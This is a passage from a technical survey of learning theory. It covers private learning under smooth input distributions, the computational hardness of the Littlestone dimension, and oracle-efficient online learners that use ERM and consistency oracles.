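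min{ (L/α)(ln T)^(2/3), L/β }

mistakes in expectation, if β is at most α² and at most ¼. The adversary mostly repeats an uninformative example and inserts informative ones at random moments. The published rules show what the learner would answer on the informative input in every round, and privacy does not let those answers change quickly after one insertion.

If the learner publishes only its answer to the current input, it can switch rules unnoticed while that input is the uninformative example. For this game, Sanyal obtained a mistake bound that is independent of T but doubly exponential in (L + 1)².

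### Private learning under restricted inputs

Thresholds on the real line have infinite L, so no private learner works for every distribution of inputs. Generalised smoothness removes this obstacle. Blanchard and colleagues take a cover for the base measure that is fine enough to serve as a uniform cover for U, then run the exponential mechanism on it. The list does not depend on the data, so privacy is pure. Within an excess error of ε and with failure probability at most δ, the number of examples is of order

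(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² + d ln(1/z)/(αε)

where z is the base mass at which ρ reaches ε. For σ-smooth families, z = σε. For the noise 2^(−1/u), ln(1/z) is proportional to 1/ε, so the second term grows like d/(αε²) and remains finite.

For thresholds with a uniform base measure and σ = 0.01, a list of 10,000 evenly spaced cuts contains, for every threshold, a cut that disagrees with it on at most 0.5% of inputs under any smooth distribution. With probability 95%, the exponential mechanism with α = 0.1 adds at most 244 mistakes on the sample. For 24,400 examples, that is an added error of at most 1%, plus the usual sampling error. The learner needs the base measure only to build the list, so unlabelled public data from that measure would be enough.

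Blanchard and colleagues also prove a converse, that U is generalised smooth if every threshold-like class is privately learnable under U. Their proof turns a private learner for regions into one for ordinary thresholds on K points. It replaces each point with a random draw from a distribution in U that often lands in the corresponding region, and it selects the regions so that draws for other points seldom land there. The lower bound for chains then implies that the number of examples must be at least of order log* N(ε).

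The proof requires U to contain all mixtures of its members, but the paper's main statement of the converse omits this condition. Without it, the point masses are a counterexample. Under a point mass, all examples in a data set share one input, so a private learner only has to choose between "always 0" and "always 1". Every class is then privately learnable, although the fragmentation number is infinite. In online learning, the adversary can switch to a different point mass in every round, so it needs no mixtures.

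## What the learners cost to compute

The learners so far could use unlimited computing time. SOA must compute the Littlestone dimensions of two sets of rules in every round, and Hedge on a cover may need to store more weights than any computer could hold. For thresholds neither is a problem, because L depends only on the number of remaining cuts and SOA compares two counts. For intervals on m points, Daga and Ramu give an optimal learner whose time per round grows like log m. General classes are much harder, to a degree that depends on the adversary.

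### Computing the Littlestone dimension

Suppose a computer stores the whole class as a table, with a row for each input and a column for each rule. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017) uses the recursion for L to decide whether L is at most k. For every input on which the remaining rules disagree, the algorithm splits the rules by label and runs the same test on each part with k − 1.

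With N rules and m inputs, this takes time of order N(2m)^k. L never exceeds log₂ N, so for a table with n rows and n columns the total is about n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The computation is still impractical for 1,000 inputs and 1,000 rules, where L is at most 9 and the bound for k = 8 is about 3 × 10²⁹ steps.

A much faster method probably doesn't exist. Manurangsi and Rubinstein report that Moti Frances and Ami Litman showed in 1998 that computing L is at least as hard as computing the VC dimension, for which nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm either. Manurangsi and Rubinstein themselves show that even estimating L to within some small constant percentage takes close to n^(log n) time, assuming a randomised version of the exponential time hypothesis. The standard hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve the logic problem 3SAT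 on n variables in time 2^(o(n)).

*Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) goes further, showing that under somewhat stronger assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate L to within any factor that grows more slowly than log n. An algorithm that always answers "1" is already within a factor of log₂ n for any class with at least two rules, so under these assumptions polynomial-time algorithms can do little better.

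The proof starts from the problem of finding a large block in a table. Such a block consists of t inputs and 2^t rules that all assign 1 to each of those inputs. The reduction changes each 1 in the table to 0 with probability ½.

- If the table had a block of size t, the block now holds random labels. With probability at least 2/3, H can label t/2 of its inputs in every possible way, so L is at least t/2.
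- If the table had no block of size s, L is less than 2s. A learner can predict 0 while at least 2^s rules remain and take a majority vote afterwards. Every early mistake is on an input with label 1, so s early mistakes with 2^s rules left would form a block. The vote then starts with fewer than 2^s rules and errs fewer than s times.

An algorithm that could tell large values of L from small ones could therefore also detect large blocks, which researchers believe to be hard.

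None of this proves that good online learning is computationally hard. Manurangsi and Rubinstein point out that a fast learner might make as few mistakes as SOA even if no one can quickly compute how many that is. Their result does show that the worst-case adversary's task is computationally hard. A mistake tree for N rules has at most N leaves, so a fast adversary could be used to write out the entire tree and compute L. They wonder whether this makes the mistake-bound model too pessimistic.

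For learners, the evidence is an older result by Avrim Blum. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), there is a class that a fast learner can learn from independent samples, but that no fast learner can learn online with a mistake bound.

### Fitting past data as a single step

Software that fits models to data often works well even without theoretical guarantees. Theorists therefore study learners that have an ERM oracle, a subroutine that takes a list of labelled inputs, possibly weighted, and returns a rule in H with the fewest errors on that list. Each call counts as one step, plus the time to write down the list. A learner is oracle-efficient if the number of calls and the remaining work are both polynomial.

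With independent samples, empirical risk minimization (ERM) is enough for learning. For a finite class of N rules, one ERM call on the order of log N examples achieves a fixed accuracy. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) asked whether ERM helps as much against an unrestricted adversary. Their learner competes with N experts, which can be any predictors, and can learn about them only through two oracles. One returns the loss of a single expert on a single move by the adversary, and the other returns the best expert for any weighted list of moves.

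No learner can guarantee regret below T/2 in total time much less than √N, even if the learner is randomised and the adversary is oblivious. A known learner matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Its regret is of order N^(1/4)·√T, and its time per round barely depends on N.

For N = 10¹² experts, log₂ N is about 40 and √N is a million. Hedge's regret is at most 3.7√T, but it updates a trillion weights in every round. The oracle learner avoids this work, but its regret is about 1,000√T, so its guarantee is trivial for the first million rounds. The ERM oracle thus reduces the total time from order N to order √N, compared with order log N when the samples are independent.

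### Learners that know the class only through ERM

Hazan and Koren's bound does not involve the Littlestone dimension, so a class with small L might still be easy. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) gave the first general learner for such classes that can run on an ERM oracle. It argues that theorists should choose an oracle that is feasible in practice and then see what regret is possible, even if the bound is exponential in L.

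Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2023), in *Simple online learning with consistent oracle*, found a simpler learner. Their oracle returns some rule in H that fits a list of labelled inputs, and it need not return anything if no rule does. The learner makes at most a constant times 256^L mistakes when some rule fits all the labels. It works like this:

1. Keep a list of the examples that caused mistakes. From time to time after a mistake, ask the oracle for a rule that fits the whole list, and collect these rules.
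2. Predict by majority vote among some of the most recently collected rules.
3. If a vote gives the wrong label to x, at least half of the voters were wrong. Keep half of the voters, all of them wrong on x, and discard the rest.

Every rule the oracle returns later gives x its true label. So x can be the root of a mistake tree, with the kept rules on one side and the later rules on the other. More mistakes allow deeper trees, but all the collected rules belong to H, and H shatters no tree deeper than L.

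A learner of this kind must make many more mistakes than SOA. The adversary can force 2^(L+1) − 1 mistakes by presenting that many different inputs, contradicting every prediction, and answering each oracle call with any function that fits the labels so far. The learner then sees at most 2^(L+1) − 1 functions, and a class that small has Littlestone dimension at most L, as required. For L = 3 this forces 15 mistakes, where SOA makes at most three. Kozachinskiy and Steifer improved the lower bound to 3^L, which is 27 mistakes for L = 3, while the upper bound of 256³ is about 17 million. The right base of the exponential is between 3 and 256.

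For a class stored as a table, majority voting over all N rules is a better choice than this learner, because it is also fast and makes at most log₂ N mistakes. Ignoring constants, 256^L is smaller than log₂ N only if N exceeds 2²⁵⁶. This learner is useful for infinite classes. Some infinite classes with finite L come as a list of programs, and for some of these no program can carry out SOA. A consistency oracle is still easy to build, since the learner can go through the list until it finds a program that fits.

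Their lower bound assumes that the learner queries the oracle only about examples it has seen. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, let the learner ask about any inputs with any labels. They proved that an adversary can still force order 2^L mistakes on every learner that makes finitely many calls, including randomised ones. With arbitrary labels, it can force regret of order √(T·2^L). For L = 10 and a million rounds, this regret is about 32,000, compared with 3,200 for √(LT). The bounds are this large because the learner knows L but can find out about H only through the oracle.

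The exponential growth disappears when the learner knows the list of inputs in advance. Attias and colleagues use an even weaker oracle, which only reports whether some rule in H fits a given list of labelled inputs. The learner can build up all possible labellings of the list one input at a time, checking with the oracle whether each labelling so far can be extended by 0 and by 1. This takes order T^(d+1) calls, or about a million for thresholds with 1,000 inputs, after which the learner can use majority voting. If the learner does not know the thresholds' order along the line, a randomised learner with an ERM oracle needs only order log T calls and makes order log T mistakes.

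### Made-up examples from the base measure

A smooth adversary is easier to handle, even with arbitrary labels. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, use one ERM call per round when the learner can sample from the base measure μ. Plain ERM fails in Cover's game because the adversary can predict its choice. Their learner hides the real data among random data:

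1. In each round, draw a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean n = T/√σ.
2. Draw that many inputs from μ and label each with a fair coin.
3. Call ERM on the past examples together with the made-up ones, and predict with the rule it returns.

The learner draws fresh made-up examples in every round. This general approach is called follow the perturbed leader, where the leader is the rule that ERM would pick.

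Cover's two constant rules illustrate why it works. Suppose there is only one possible input, so σ = 1, and the game lasts a million rounds. The learner adds about a million coin tosses to the past labels. The number of heads minus the number of tails has a standard deviation of 1,000, so the probability that one new real label changes which rule leads is at most about 0.0004. Over the whole game, this sensitivity adds about 400 mistakes. The random labels also pull ERM away from the best rule, which adds about another 400. The total regret is at most about 800, twice the unavoidable regret for these two rules.

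For a general class, the two costs depend on n in opposite ways. Made-up examples mislead ERM by order √(dn), because the best rule fits n coin tosses that much better than average. The sensitivity to a single real example is of order √(d/(nσ)) per round, ignoring logarithms. To see where σ comes from, suppose the adversary draws an input from a smooth distribution. A collection of n draws from μ already contains roughly nσ points that could pass for draws from that distribution, so one more is hard to notice. Setting T√(d/(nσ)) equal to √(dn) gives n = T/√σ and regret of order

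√(dT/√σ)

up to logarithms. The random number of examples in step 1 is what makes this calculation work. With a Poisson total, the counts of made-up examples at different inputs are independent of one another.

Without computational limits, the regret depends on 1/σ only through a logarithm. For d = 1 and a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms of T, reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises √(T ln(1/σ)) from about 2,100 to 3,700, and raises the efficient learner's bound, √(T/√σ), from about 3,200 to 31,600. The efficient learner's calls also take more computation, since each list of made-up examples grows from about ten million to a billion.

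Haghtalab and colleagues proved that methods of this kind cannot have a better rate in σ. Their bound for arbitrary algorithms is weaker and applies only to learners whose running time is well below √(d/σ), which have regret of at least order √(T·√(d/σ)). A learner that runs for longer might therefore still come close to logarithmic dependence on 1/σ.

They also have a method for real-valued labels, which needs two calls per round and has regret of order √(dT/σ). It is nearly the same as the learner for a known list of inputs, but its list consists of random draws from μ, about 100 ln(T)/σ for each remaining round. By the coupling argument, these draws very likely include the inputs the adversary will choose. For a million rounds and σ = 0.01, the first call needs more than 10¹¹ draws.

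Block, Dagan and colleagues found oracle-efficient learners for the same game at the same time, but their regret grows faster as σ shrinks.

If μ is uniform on M points, any adversary on those points is smooth with σ = 1/M, so these results also cover unrestricted inputs from a finite set. The regret of the one-call method is then of order √(T·√(dM)). For thresholds on a million points over a million rounds, that is about 31,600, compared with 4,400 for √(LT).

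### Random weights on past inputs

A learner that does not know μ cannot make up examples, but it can add noise to the inputs it has already seen. Two groups published this idea in autumn 2026.

Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, study the game of Lazaric and Munos, in which inputs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution and an adaptive adversary chooses the labels. In each round, the learner draws a fresh standard normal number for every past input, multiplies it by 4√(ln T), and adds the result to the score of every rule that gives 1 to that input. An ERM call then finds the rule with the best total. The regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. The previous best oracle-efficient rate for unrestricted adaptive labels was T^(3/4), which is about 32 times √T when T is a million rounds.

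The proof concerns near-leaders, the rules that come close to leading after the noise is added. A new label can change the learner's prediction only if the near-leaders disagree about the current input. For thresholds, this means the input lies between two near-leading cuts. Buzaglo and Hazan show that near-leaders disagree on only about √n of the n past inputs, ignoring other factors. The new input comes from the same distribution, so the chance of a disagreement is about 1/√n, and these chances add up to order √T over T rounds. Extending the result from past inputs to the new one is difficult because the adversary's labels depend on the past inputs. The bound also contains the factor (ln T)², which is about 190 for a million rounds, so the guarantee is useful only in very long games.

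Voitovych and colleagues proved in October 2026 that almost the same method works for smooth inputs with an unknown base measure. Their learner is the only oracle-efficient one so far for that game with arbitrary labels. In every round, it takes the past labels, written as +1 and −1, subtracts a fresh standard normal number from each, and calls ERM with the results as weights. A label of +1 might become 0.4 or 2.1, and about 16% of the labels change sign. The learner then predicts with the rule that ERM returns.

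The learner does not need to know μ, σ or T. The assumptions are that H has finite VC dimension and that each input is σ-smooth given all earlier inputs, labels and predictions, for one fixed μ. The adversary may be adaptive, and the benchmark is the best rule in hindsight. The expected regret is at most of order

d · ln²(2T/σ) · √(T/σ)

Hedge appears only in the proof, as a learner that nobody has to run:

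1. Imagine Hedge on a finite cover, using the same noisy labels. The noise smooths both learners, so their average predictions on the past inputs nearly agree.
2. The argument that limits how often smooth inputs can surprise ERM carries this agreement over to the next input, in most rounds.
3. Hedge's usual bound needs η to shrink like 1/√T, but here η stays constant. The random weights keep its predictions stable anyway, which gives regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithms.

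The first two steps contribute √d times as much to the rate as the third, so the final rate is √d times the best possible one. This factor disappears if some rule in H fits all the labels. The proof of Buzaglo and Hazan does not carry over directly, because the regions where near-leaders disagree can have infinite VC dimension even when H has d = 1.

Even if the constant were 1, the bound for d = 1 and σ = 0.01 would fall below T only after about 25 million rounds, compared with 280 million for R-Cover. Voitovych and colleagues first obtained a weaker rate, T^(3/4)·d^(1/4)/√σ, using a 2024 method for independent inputs. They report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then proposed the Gaussian version.

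The method extends to real-valued rules with convex losses that change no faster than the prediction does. In round t, the learner averages t independent noisy fits, which takes t calls. The guarantee again compares the learner with the best rule in hindsight, unlike Blanchard's regression bound. Regret grows more slowly than T even if the fat-shattering dimension grows like a power of the required precision.

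The table compares regret with and without unlimited computation when labels may be arbitrary, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The oracle learners use one ERM call per round, except in the first row, where the lower bound holds for any finite number of calls.

| Inputs | Unlimited computation | With an ERM oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | √(LT) | at least √(T·2^L) |
| Known list | √(dT) | T^(3/4)·d^(1/4) |
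| Smooth, known μ | √(dT) | √(dT)/σ^(1/4) |
| Smooth, unknown μ | √(dT/σ) | d√(T/σ) |
| Independent, unknown distribution | √(dT) | √(dT) |

Knowing μ therefore helps a learner less when it makes one ERM call per round. For d = 1 and σ = 0.000001, it lowers the rate by a factor of about 32, compared with 1,000 for a learner with unlimited computation.
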